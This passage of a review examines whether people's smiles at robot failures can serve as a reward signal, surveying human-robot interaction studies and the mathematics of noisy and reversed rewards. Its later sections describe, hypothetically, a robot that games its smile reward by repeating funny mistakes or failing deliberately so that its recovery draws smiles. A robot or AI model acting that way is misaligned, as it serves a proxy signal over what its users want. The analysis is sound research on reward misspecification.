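Guests and passersby can see a robot fail without having asked it to do anything. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) collected reactions from such bystanders in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*. They recruited 109 people online and recorded their faces by webcam as they watched 46 short videos. Forty showed a person or a machine failing at something, and six showed a task going well. The researchers excluded 55 people who had reacted to too few videos or whose recordings were unusable, which left 2,452 recordings from 54 people.

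Some people smiled and laughed at the failures, others looked worried, and some never reacted. People reacted differently to the same video, and one person's reactions could vary a lot between videos. When a failure was easy to predict, as when a robot rocked back and forth before falling, people's faces began to change before it happened. Bremers and colleagues, whose collection of reactions is the largest, don't report how many of the recordings contain a smile.

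The study gives some idea of how much people's reactions differ. The researchers trained three versions of a program to detect failures from viewers' faces. All three did well on people whose faces they had trained on. On new people, two did no better than chance and the third averaged about 64 percent accuracy. A robot that has learned how one member of a household reacts to a dropped cup might therefore misread the others.

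A later study, *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), showed participants ten videos of robots failing, ten of people failing and ten with no failure, and recorded their expressions with infrared cameras on a neckband. It was also about detecting errors, and it reports no smiling rate either.

### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Result |
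|---|---|---|---|
| Giuliani and colleagues | Five experiments, with people alone or in groups | Smiles and laughs in 578 error situations | 0.54 smiles and 0.17 laughs per situation |
| Mirnig and colleagues | Laboratory, one person with a faulty humanoid robot | Smiles or laughs in 152 error situations | 0.39 per situation |
| Barnard and colleagues | Laboratory, human actor playing a laundry robot | Laughs during whole sessions with 42 people | About 3 per person |
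| Liu and colleagues | Conversations with three failures in a row, 26 adults | Signs of confusion and frustration | No smiling rate |
| Parreira and colleagues | School, three failures in a row, 50 children | Signs of amusement after each failure | Low and steady |
| Stiber and colleagues | University hallway, with people alone or in groups | Share of 43 errors that drew a smile or laugh | 60% smiles, 35% laughs |
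| Bremers and colleagues | Online videos, 54 people watching | 2,452 recorded reactions | No smiling rate |

The first two results are the easiest to compare because both are averages per error situation. Everyone in Mirnig and colleagues' experiment was alone with the robot, so the fairest comparison is with Giuliani and colleagues' single users. These users averaged 0.37 smiles and 0.05 laughs per situation, and the total of 0.42 is close to the 0.39 in Mirnig and colleagues' experiment. The similarity may be partly coincidental, since Mirnig and colleagues counted only reactions towards the robot.

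The 60 percent from the hallway is the share of errors at which anyone smiled, while the 0.54 in the first row is the average number of smiles per situation, which repeated smiles can raise. The share of situations with any smile in Giuliani and colleagues' videos must therefore be below 54 percent. People in the hallway may have smiled at failures somewhat more often, though 43 errors are too few to be sure. The gap in laughter is wider, at 35 percent in the hallway and no more than 17 percent in the videos.

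The laundry figure can't be compared with any of these because it includes laughs when nothing had gone wrong. The children's result can't be compared with them either, because the coders judged whether a child looked amused and did not count smiles. It might therefore leave out children who smiled out of frustration or politeness.

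## Whether people smile more at failures than at successes

The customers in the university hallway smiled at 60 percent of the coffee robot's errors. To interpret a smile, we also need to know how often they smiled when the robot did something right. If they smiled at 90 percent of its successes, a smile would be a weak sign that it had done well. If they smiled at 60 percent, a smile would carry no information about whether it had succeeded. If they smiled at only 30 percent, a robot that treated smiles as praise would learn the opposite of what people wanted.

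To find out whether people smile more at failures than at successes, researchers have to count smiles after both, but few have done so. Most of those who record faces want a program that detects robots' errors, so they compare errors with the rest of the recording, which is mostly uneventful.

To help a robot decide whether a smile is praise, researchers need to compare people's reactions to failures with their reactions to successes, not with their reactions when nothing happens. Suppose an owner smiles when a robot drops a cup, smiles again when it pours coffee without spilling for the first time, and looks blank for the hour in between. Comparing the drop with the blank hour would suggest that smiles go with failure, but comparing it with the coffee would show no difference.

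In the hallway, Stiber and colleagues recorded reactions outside the errors too, but counted them per interaction and not per event.

| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two percentages for smiling aren't directly comparable, because an interaction lasted much longer than an error. But nobody grimaced outside the errors, and the extra time makes that result more convincing. In this hallway, a grimace was a fairly good sign of an error, while a smile was not, because people also smiled when there was no error.

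### Teaching a robot to dance

*Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016) came closer to comparing people's reactions to a robot's failures and successes. In the study, 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, one limb at a time. The person stretched out an arm or leg, pulled it back, stretched it out again and shook it, then waved both arms overhead. The robot performed what it had learned so far and asked whether it had danced correctly. The person answered "affirmative" or "negative", and after a "negative" taught the limb again.

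The participants' answers therefore determined what counted as a mistake, and a "negative" answer meant roughly that they didn't want the robot to dance that way again. The researchers had programmed the robot to make one mistake, and it made others when it misread people's movements.

Two coders counted the participants' visible reactions. The table gives the average number per interval, where an interval is the robot's performance of one limb or the pause after its question.

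| Reaction | Limb danced correctly | Limb danced incorrectly | Pause before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Hayes and colleagues' table shows that people smiled and nodded about twice as often when the robot made a mistake as when it danced correctly. This contradicts their discussion, which links smiles and nods to correct performance. The discussion also links frowns and head shakes to mistakes, and the table supports that.

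The text and the table could both be accurate if the robot danced far more limbs correctly than incorrectly, but Hayes and colleagues don't report how many there were of each. Suppose it danced 100 correctly and 20 incorrectly. At the rates in the table, people would smile about seven times during the correct limbs and three times during the incorrect ones. Most smiles would then accompany correct dancing, and someone who smiled would usually go on to say "affirmative", as the researchers noticed. But incorrect limbs would make up 17 percent of all limbs and 30 percent of those with a smile, so a smile should still make the robot less confident that it had danced correctly.

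The sample of 11 people is too small to show whether people smile more at failures than at successes. The participants averaged about 32 reactions each, but one of them produced about 78, more than a fifth of the total, and three hardly reacted. One expressive person who found the mistakes funny could account for the whole difference in smiling. Hayes and colleagues ran no significance tests on the averages because they thought the sample was too small.

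The researchers also counted reactions per interval without adjusting for the interval's length, and people have more time to smile during a longer dance. One version of the deliberate mistake added three movements to the usual five, and the other cut the sequence to two. If the robot made both versions equally often, the deliberate mistakes would have averaged about the same length as the correct sequence, so length probably doesn't explain a doubling. The accidental mistakes could still have taken longer.

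A bigger problem is that the coders put every reaction during a limb's movements in the same category, because they couldn't pinpoint when people noticed a mistake. One participant nodded after each correct movement of a limb the robot had previously got wrong, and stopped nodding when it made another mistake. The nods signalled approval of the correct movements but would count as reactions to an incorrect limb. Some of the smiles may have signalled approval in the same way.

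Hayes and colleagues suggest that a person may be amused by a robot's first mistake and show ordinary negative reactions to later ones, as seemed to happen with some participants. This would fit the laundry experiment, where reactions usually weakened as errors continued. It would also mean that averaging all mistakes together hides a change in what a smile indicates. Four participants partly blamed their own teaching for the robot's failures, so some of the smiles may instead have shown embarrassment.

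Nearly all the other reactions also became more common during mistakes. Frowns increased about two and a half times, slightly more than smiles did, and head shakes went from almost never occurring to occurring during one in five incorrect limbs. The extra smiles may therefore be part of a general increase in expressiveness.

### Errors against the rest of the recording

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2023), in *On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI*, used much more data but made the less useful comparison. They combined three data collections with 73 people in total:

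- Twelve people built tables out of plastic pipes while a robot arm handed them the parts. It once failed to grasp a pipe and once picked the wrong one.
- Thirty-three people prepared recipes, and a robot arm twice gave them the wrong ingredient.
- Twenty-eight people showed a robot arm how to unpack groceries or sort pipes, then watched it make mistakes such as dropping a box.

The collections contain 126 errors, and people reacted visibly to 79.53 percent of them, after 3.00 seconds on average. Software measured the strength of 17 facial action units three times a second. AU12, which pulls up the lip corners, and AU6, which raises the cheeks, were both stronger during error moments than at other times.

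These averages do not show whether people smile more at failures than at successes. People were reacting to errors for only about 13 of the 457 minutes. The rest includes the robot's successes, such as correctly delivered pipes, but also long stretches in which people fitted pipes together, read recipes or waited. Even if people had grinned at every correct pipe, those few seconds would hardly have changed the average for the rest of the time.

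The other action units also suggest that the difference is not specific to smiling. AU15, which pulls the lip corners down, was stronger during errors too. Some movements, including raised eyebrows, were weaker, so people were not moving every part of their faces more. In the pipe-building task, where people had their own work to do, neither AU6 nor AU12 differed significantly between errors and other moments.

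The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they compared individual moments rather than people or errors. The average reaction lasted about seven seconds, so one reaction could supply more than 20 similar measurements.

In *Static and temporal differences in social signals between error-free and erroneous situations*, Cahya, Ramakrishnan and Giuliani (2019) compared how 50 people reacted when a robot they were working with made deliberate errors and when it didn't. During the errors, people made more facial expressions, which lasted longer, and they moved their heads and shifted their gaze more often. This result covers facial expressions in general, so it doesn't show whether smiles increased as much as frowns did. The error-free situations also may not include a success that anyone would react to.

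### When a success also draws a reaction

In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people taught a robot arm to unpack two boxes of pasta. The robot placed the first box correctly and dropped the second, so each person saw a success and a failure at the same task a short time apart. The researchers trained a program to distinguish people's reactions to the drop from the rest of the recording, rather than counting smiles after each outcome.

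When tested on participants it hadn't been trained on, the program detected every drop but raised an average of 0.61 false alarms per session. In this experiment and a follow-up with five people, all the false alarms came from reactions to other things the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. Some people looked relieved when the robot worked properly after an error, and the program classified this as another error.

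The researchers illustrate the problem with two pictures in which a person's reaction looks similar. In one, the robot has just put a pipe in the right bin. In the other, it is pushing the bin with the pipe. The program could detect the reaction but needed more context to tell whether the robot had done something good or bad.

Still, although everyone saw both a drop and a correct placement, the program detected more drops than it raised false alarms. This suggests that people reacted more consistently to the drop than to the success. But the program used the whole face, so smiles may have had little effect on its decisions. The researchers had also left four people out of the training and the main test: two who showed no reaction to the drop and two who kept reacting to the robot's ordinary movements.

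A later system, described in Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, treats a reaction only as a sign of a possible error. When the person's face or speech suggests that something has gone wrong, the robot pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" A robot designed to treat smiles as praise has just as much reason to check with the person first.

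### Replies to good and bad answers

Failures and successes are easier to compare in conversations, because people usually reply to both good and bad answers. *A Systematic Cross-Corpus Analysis of Human Reactions to Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, Tran and colleagues, 2021) measured people's faces while they spoke, and compared what they said after a failure with what they said when the robot had behaved properly.

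The recordings came from two tasks. In one, 44 people made spring rolls with instructions from a talking robot head or an Amazon Echo speaker. The devices sometimes gave wrong instructions, repeated themselves or answered late. In the other, people and a NAO robot discussed how to rank a list of items, for example by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. The robot sometimes ignored people, gave wrong answers or asked them to repeat what they had said.

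| Average during people's replies | Cooking, no failure | Cooking, failure | Ranking, no failure | Ranking, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of AU12 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Strength of AU6 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Number of words | 4.4 | 7.3 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| Score for positive words | 12.1 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.3 |

People smiled more strongly after failures when they were cooking, but less strongly after failures when they were ranking items. All four differences in AU12 and AU6 were statistically significant. Kontogiorgos and colleagues call the smiling results contradictory and suggest that they may depend on the task, or on whether people realized that the failures were deliberate.

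Another possibility is that smiling was linked to talking, since in both tasks people smiled more strongly in the situation where they said more. A failure in the kitchen gave them something to discuss, while a failure in the ranking task interrupted a discussion. This would fit the evidence that smiles depend on company and conversation, but two tasks are too few to test it.

The cooks' smiles don't look like approval, because their replies after failures scored about half as high for positive words as their other replies. Part of that drop may come from routine acknowledgments such as "great", which people would have less reason to say after a bad instruction. Even so, a robot that learned from the cooks' words would have learned something different from one that learned from their smiles.

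The reversal can also mislead software. The researchers trained a program to recognize failures in the ranking task from people's faces, gaze and head positions, then tested it on the cooking task. It was right 41 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A program can do worse than guessing when a cue is more common with failures in one task and with successes in the other, as smiling was here, though other cues may have caused the low score. Training on the cooking task and testing on the ranking task gave about 50 percent.

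In these recordings, the researchers had decided in advance which of the robot's turns were failures, but in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), the participants decided. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with a robot head. After replying to each of the robot's turns, they pressed a button to show whether they thought that turn was a mistake or inappropriate. They marked 27 percent of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

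The researchers tried several programs that looked for signs of these mistakes in people's faces. The best scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Seventeen people then watched 20 of the exchanges without sound. Six of the 20 contained a mistake, so answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70 percent of the time. The viewers were right 56 percent of the time on average.

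If people had smiled much more or much less after mistakes than after good answers, the programs should have been able to use the difference. Their failure suggests that any difference was small. It doesn't show that there was none, because the programs examined only short pieces of each video, and their method for choosing the pieces missed about 40 percent of the important moments in a test. The button may also have changed how people behaved. Someone who can report a mistake by pressing a button has less reason to react with their face, as Janssens and colleagues acknowledge.

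### The comparison researchers still need

A better experiment would have a robot attempt the same action many times in front of the same person, succeeding or failing in random order. The researchers would count the person's smiles for a fixed number of seconds after each attempt and ask whether the person wanted the robot to do that again.

Some existing recordings contain much of the data needed for such a comparison. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides facial measurements of 72 people who played a video game with a robot and pressed keys to give it feedback, and of 40 people who sat for a robot photographer and rated its actions. Researchers could compare AU12 after actions people rated well and actions they rated badly, but they would have to exclude some of the photographer's actions because it sometimes told people to smile.

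Candon and colleagues found that in both sets of recordings, people's faces became less expressive as the session went on, so the order of successes and failures matters. If a robot fails mostly at the start, while it is still learning, people may smile more at its failures simply because they haven't yet lost interest.

Direct comparisons have given mixed results so far. People smiled more at failures than at successes in the dance lesson and the cooking task, but less in the ranking task. In the computerized geography quiz, they smiled more after wrong answers than after right ones, but the mistakes were their own. Cui and colleagues found that smiles were not strongly related to either good or bad events. Most likely, a smile mainly shows that something caught the person's attention, and the situation determines whether that was more often a failure or a success.

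In a home, people may often smile more at a robot's failures than at its successes. An owner has little reason to look up each time a robot loads the dishwasher correctly, but will probably notice if it breaks a plate. For routine work like this, comparing errors with uneventful time is useful because most of the robot's successes are uneventful for the owner. Successes are more likely to draw smiles when they are new or follow a run of failures, as when the coffee robot finally picked up a capsule. A smile may therefore become a less reliable sign of approval as the robot improves, because its failures will be more surprising than before and its successes less so.

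## What these smiles do to a reward inferred from faces

A robot that treats smiles as praise may learn slowly, learn nothing, or learn the opposite of what people want. The outcome depends on *p*, the probability that a person smiles after an action they wanted, and *q*, the probability that they smile after one they didn't want. If smiles were perfect evidence of approval, *p* would be 1 and *q* would be 0. In practice *p* is lower, because people often don't smile when things go well, and *q* is higher, because they also smile out of politeness, embarrassment, frustration and amusement.

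### Slower learning

Suppose the robot gives an action a score of 1 when the person smiles and 0 when they don't. Wanted actions will average *p* and unwanted ones *q*, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to *p* − *q*. A routine that gives the person what they want a fraction *g* of the time has this average score:

average score = *q* + (*p* − *q*) × *g*

If *p* is greater than *q*, better routines still score higher, but the differences are smaller and harder to tell from chance. Polite smiles shrink the differences further. If a person smiles politely half the time regardless of what the robot does, the differences halve, because on those occasions the face looks the same after any action.

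To estimate how many trials the robot needs, we can compare the gap with the variation due to chance. After *n* trials each of a wanted and an unwanted action, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is the square root of [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *n*. If we require the gap to be at least two standard errors, the robot needs this many trials of each action:

*n* = 4[*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

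With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, that is about four trials. With 0.6 and 0.4 it is 48, and with 0.55 and 0.45 it is 198. The number of trials grows roughly as 1/(*p* − *q*)², so halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly quadruples it.

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, found the same relationship for programs that repeatedly choose among several actions and receive unreliable feedback. Their work was inspired by a 1965 survey technique in which people secretly flip a coin to decide how to answer a sensitive question. No single answer reveals the truth about the person who gave it, but researchers who know the odds can still estimate how common the behavior is. Gajane and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much their algorithms lose by choosing the wrong actions, which grows as 1/(*p* − *q*)². With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the limit is 25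 times as high as with perfect feedback. They also proved a lower limit for any reasonably efficient algorithm, so a better algorithm could not avoid most of this added loss.

### Learning the wrong thing

If *p* and *q* are equal, every action gets the same average score and the robot has nothing to learn from. If *q* is greater than *p*, worse routines get higher scores.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this develops over time when engineers train a language model. The model produces several answers to the same question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. The checker sometimes makes mistakes, so *p* is the probability that it accepts a good answer and *q* the probability that it accepts a bad one. If *u* is the model's probability of giving a bad answer, it changes at this rate:

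d*u*/d*t* = −η × (*p* − *q*)/σ × *u*²(1 − *u*)²

Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Both are positive, so the sign of *p* − *q* decides the outcome. If *p* is greater, bad answers die out, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If *q* is greater, bad answers take over.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to write Python code with a deliberately corrupted reward. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *p* was greater than *q* and fell when *q* was greater. This supports the mathematics, but the errors were artificial and in the marking of code, so we can't use the experiment to estimate *p* and *q* for faces.

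### Why more data can make the robot surer of a wrong answer

Misleading smiles average out over many trials if *p*, the chance of a smile after the wanted action, is greater than *q*, the chance of a smile after the unwanted one. If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, a robot that chooses whichever action drew more smiles, and tosses a coin for ties, will choose the unwanted one about 19 percent of the time after ten trials of each action and about 0.2 percent of the time after 100.

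If the probabilities are reversed, the robot will choose the unwanted action about 81 percent of the time after ten trials and 99.8 percent after 100. More data makes the robot more confident in both cases, even though its conclusion here is wrong.

The effect of misleading smiles on the inferred reward depends on whether the robot's actions cause them. If a camera sometimes mistakes a shadow for a smile, it is about as likely to do so after a good action as after a bad one, so the errors affect both scores equally. But an amused smile at a dropped cup is a reaction to the fall, and will tend to recur when the next cup falls.

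*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows how much random error in a reward a learner can tolerate. It reports a model's best average score on unit tests, which check whether code works, after training with different error rates. The score was 0.892 when the reward was wrong for 5 percent of good answers and 5 percent of bad ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30 percent. At 50 percent, where the reward gives no information about whether an answer is correct, the score was 0.781, much of which presumably comes from abilities the model had before training.

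These results are encouraging for robots that learn from noisy reactions, although they come from single training runs. The comparison also doesn't cover a robot whose mistakes draw more smiles than its successes, because no error rate was above 50 percent and so *q* was never greater than *p*.

### An example from the dance lesson

The Hokey Pokey lesson can illustrate the reversed case, though 11 people are too few for reliable estimates. Hayes and colleagues counted an average of 0.07 smiles per correct limb and 0.15 per incorrect one.

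These are average numbers of smiles, not probabilities, since someone can smile twice at the same limb. If smiles occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−average). That gives *p* = 0.068 and *q* = 0.139.

Dividing *p* by *q* gives a likelihood ratio of 0.49, so a smile should roughly halve the odds that the robot danced correctly. Suppose the robot is 80 percent confident that it got a limb right, which is odds of 4 to 1. After a smile, the odds should fall to about 1.9 to 1, or 66 percent. If the person doesn't smile, the robot's confidence should rise only to 81 percent, because people usually didn't smile at correct limbs either.

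The same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.46 for a frown, so in these figures a smile is almost as strong a sign of a mistake as a frown. A robot that treated frowns as criticism and smiles as praise would misread only the smiles.

Suppose a robot tries to maximize smiles and can choose between two dance routines. It performs one correctly 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent.

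| Routine | Calculation | Probability of a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.068 + 0.1 × 0.139 | 0.075 |
| Correct 50% of the time | 0.5 × 0.068 + 0.5 × 0.139 | 0.103 |

The robot will prefer the worse routine. If it could also choose to get every limb wrong, it would prefer that to both.

The Poisson assumption has little effect on the ratio, since dividing 0.07 by 0.15 gives 0.47 without it. The small sample matters far more. In the ranking task, where people smiled less strongly after a robot's failures, the ratio could well be above 1. A robot that used the dance lesson's ratio in that task might mistake signs of success for signs of failure.

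### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know *p* and *q*, they can correct the scores. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to do this for programs that learn from examples with some labels flipped at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) adapted the method to rewards.

Let r₊ be the reward the robot should get for a wanted action and r₋ the reward it should get for an unwanted one. The robot then uses these scores:

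score for a smile = [(1 − *q*) × r₊ − (1 − *p*) × r₋] / (*p* − *q*)

score for no smile = [*p* × r₋ − *q* × r₊] / (*p* − *q*)

Suppose a wanted action has a true reward of +1 and draws a smile with probability *p* = 0.6, while an unwanted action has a true reward of −1 and draws a smile with probability *q* = 0.4. The corrected scores are +5 for a smile and −5 for no smile. The average score is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 for a wanted action and 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 for an unwanted one, which matches the true rewards.

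The correction makes the average right but individual scores much more variable. If the robot scored a smile as +1 and no smile as −1, the variance would be 0.96. With the correction it is 24, which is 25 times as high, so the robot needs correspondingly more trials. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of trials their method needs grows by a factor of at most about 1/(*p* − *q*)², which is also 25 here.

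Natarajan and colleagues assume that *p* is greater than *q*, but the formula also works when it isn't. With the rates from the dance lesson, a smile scores about −25 and no smile about +2.9. The robot would treat each smile as strong criticism and each blank face as mild praise, and the average score for correct dancing would be +1.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction in computer games by randomly corrupting the rewards. In one game, a program balances a pole on a moving cart for a maximum score of 200. At a high noise level, a standard learning method averaged 57 without the correction and 178 with it.

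The researchers chose the error rates in these tests, but a household robot would not know the rates for its owner's face. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this as the bottleneck in using such methods, since most need the rates in advance.

Wang and colleagues also tried estimating the rates during learning. Their program treats the most common reward for an action in a given situation as the true one, then counts how often rewards differ from it. In the pole game this worked almost as well as knowing the rates, with an average of 172. It would fail in the dance lesson because people didn't smile at most limbs, whether the robot danced them correctly or not, so the program would treat every limb as wrong.

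### Why smiles alone can't reveal what they mean

A robot can't work out *p* and *q* from smiles alone, however long it watches its owner. If the owner smiles at 10.3 percent of its attempts at routine A and 7.5 percent of its attempts at routine B, at least three explanations fit those rates.

| Explanation | *p* | *q* | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner smiles more at mistakes | 0.068 | 0.139 | 50% | 90% |
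| The owner smiles more at successes | 0.139 | 0.068 | 50% | 10% |
| The owner smiles only at successes | 0.200 | 0 | 52% | 37% |

If the owner smiles more at mistakes, B is the better routine; otherwise, A is. Observing more smiles would let the robot measure the 10.3 and 7.5 percent figures more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit. Swapping "wanted" and "unwanted" throughout any explanation produces another that predicts exactly the same smiles.

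In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who pursues a goal competently can behave exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always acts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these two descriptions are about equally simple, so a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the second. They conclude that the observer has to assume something about people that observation alone can't supply. Their proof is about choices rather than faces, but it applies naturally to an owner who might be smiling at what they like or at what they dislike.

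A fairly weak assumption can be enough. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, studied programs that receive feedback without knowing what it means. The program looks for a policy and an interpretation of the feedback at the same time. It tries to make the policy look as much better than random behavior as possible, and the size of this apparent advantage is a product:

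apparent advantage = (policy's success rate − random success rate) × (how well the interpretation separates good from bad)

Interpreting the feedback backward makes the second factor negative. If the policy is also worse than random, the product is positive again, so the worst policy can look good.

Xie and colleagues choose between the correct solution and the backward one by assuming that random actions usually fail. If random actions succeed 10 percent of the time, a perfect policy's success rate is 90 percentage points above random, while the worst possible policy's is only 10 points below. With an equally sharp interpretation in each case, the correct solution looks nine times as good as the backward one. If random actions succeed half the time, the two look equally good.

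One test of the idea used a program that had to name handwritten digits. After a right answer it received a picture of a one, and after a wrong answer a picture of a zero, with no explanation of either. It learned to name 82 percent of the digits correctly, compared with 86 percent for a program that received the reward directly.

The assumption suits a robot that starts out moving at random, since most random movements won't put a cup on a table. It suits a competent robot less well, because choosing at random between two sensible ways to carry the cup may succeed most of the time.

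Xie and colleagues also assume that feedback depends only on whether the action was good. This seems wrong for smiles, because dropping a spoon and mishearing an order are both failures, but dropping the spoon may be much funnier.

In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) let the meaning of feedback vary between people. They used data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. A version of their program that distinguished only satisfaction from its absence interpreted feedback backward and drew about 34 percent more dislikes (plausible range 14 to 56 percent) than the service's existing system.

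People ignore most recommendations, so likes and dislikes are both unusual reactions that depend on the image. The program could detect a reaction to an image but could not tell whether it was good or bad. Maghakian and colleagues added a third state, indifference, and specified that a dislike was definitely negative. The new version performed about as well as the existing system.

A smile at a robot's mistake could cause the same confusion, because it is also an occasional reaction to a particular event. Some people also give a clearly negative signal, like the laundry participant who laughed at errors and then said "no". If a robot could interpret "no", it could learn that this person's laughter often accompanied mistakes.

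*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps, but only when the reward comes at the end. It leaves feedback during the task to future work. People often react to a robot partway through a task, as they did when the coffee robot dropped a capsule and carried on brewing.

### When the rates change

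So far, *p* and *q* have been constant, but people get used to a robot and its mistakes. Suppose *p* stays at 0.2, while *q* starts at 0.6 and falls by a fifth each time the robot repeats a mistake. By the sixth mistake, *q* is slightly below *p*, so a smile has become a weak sign of success. A robot that averages all the smiles it has seen will react late, because its average score for the mistake will stay above 0.2 until the fifteenth mistake.

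Outdated rates can also make a correction harmful. Suppose engineers measure *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6 on the first day, so the corrected scores are −5 for a smile and +5 for no smile. Wanted actions then average +1 and unwanted ones −1. If *q* later falls to 0.2 because the mistakes are no longer funny, unwanted actions will average +3 while wanted ones still average +1, and the robot will learn to make mistakes.

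These numbers are invented, and the evidence on real changes is mixed. Reactions usually weakened with repetition in the laundry experiment, but the schoolchildren grew more frustrated. Since people also smile when they are frustrated, *q* could stay high after they stop being amused.

Parreira and colleagues found that the children also took longer to respond after each failure, and that their response times varied most after the third. A robot that counts smiles for a fixed few seconds would therefore miss more smiles as failures accumulated, even if the children smiled just as often.

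*p* can change too. For example, some of the coffee robot's customers were pleased that it hadn't repeated an earlier error. Stiber and colleagues saw this even within one visit, when an error spoiled the first drink but not the second. People reacted to the second drink at the step where the first had gone wrong. A success can therefore draw more smiles because of an earlier failure, so a robot that planned several steps ahead to maximize smiles might fail first so that its recovery would draw more of them.

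Programs may be able to track some of these changes. Those that Liu and colleagues trained on each person's reactions were 84 percent accurate at identifying which of several successive failures the person was reacting to, though that figure may be as optimistic as their figure for detecting errors.

### Learning to fail amusingly

When a robot takes a smile at its mistake as praise, it becomes slightly more likely to repeat the mistake, which may draw another smile. No published experiment appears to have shown a robot learning to fail this way, but researchers have observed most of the steps separately.

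Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to shape the humor of a robot*, rewarded a robot only for smiles and laughter, and it learned which kinds of jokes, sounds and grimaces its listener found funny. In a study with 24 participants, it did significantly better than a version that didn't learn. That reward suited a robot comedian, but people also smile and laugh at robots' mistakes. If the robot had been able to drop things and people had laughed, the same reward would have favored dropping them.

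If a robot can make many different mistakes, the loop can occur even when *q*, the average across those mistakes, is lower than *p*. Suppose correct actions draw a smile 40 percent of the time. Nine of the robot's ten possible mistakes draw one 5 percent of the time, but the tenth is very funny and draws one 80 percent of the time. If the mistakes are equally common, *q* is only 12.5 percent, and a smile is good evidence that the robot did well. A robot that maximizes smiles will still end up making the funny mistake, because it compares individual actions, not averages. Engineers who measured only *p* and *q* would not expect this.

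Fading amusement would weaken the loop but might not stop it. Suppose a correct action draws a smile 10 percent of the time. A mistake draws one 60 percent of the time when mistakes are very rare, and this rate falls linearly to zero as the share of actions that are mistakes rises to 100 percent. A robot that keeps shifting towards whatever currently draws more smiles will make more mistakes until they account for 83 percent of its actions, when mistakes and correct actions draw smiles equally often. People then smile at it 10 percent of the time, as often as if it never made a mistake.

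A more sophisticated robot might take into account that people smile less at a mistake when it is repeated. It would fail at about 42 percent of its tasks, and people would smile about 20 percent of the time. It would be better at getting smiles, but its owner would still have to put up with the failures.

Facebook may already have made the same error by treating any reaction to a post as approval. According to Maghakian and colleagues, one version of its ranking formula treated emoji reactions, including "haha" and "angry", as five times as valuable as likes, and a later version promoted posts that drew comments. Critics accused the company of promoting toxic, low-quality news. In the researchers' simulation, a program that maximized comments left readers of three out of five news outlets more dissatisfied.

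A robot must also be able to repeat its mistake for the loop to start. If it drops a cup because the handle is wet, there may be no action for the smile to reinforce. If it drops the cup because it has just tried a looser grip, the smile will make that grip more likely.

A direct reward for doing the job would often prevent the loop. If a success earns 1 point on top of any smiles, a robot with the dance lesson's rates would prefer to fail only if each smile were worth more than about 14 points. The protection is weaker when a mistake is much funnier. If *q* exceeds *p* by 0.5, that threshold falls to 2 points. Engineers are most likely to rely on faces when the robot can't measure its own success, and then there may be no direct reward to offset the smiles.

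## Robots and programs that learned from faces

Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups built robots and programs that learned from people's faces. Some groups fixed the value of a smile in advance, while others had their programs estimate it from button presses, ratings or the money at stake.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 experiment in which Joost Broekens gave facial expressions fixed numbers and added them to a robot's ordinary reward. The robot learned faster than one that had only the ordinary reward. The person wore nine stickers on their face to help the software recognize expressions.

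### A fixed score for a happy face

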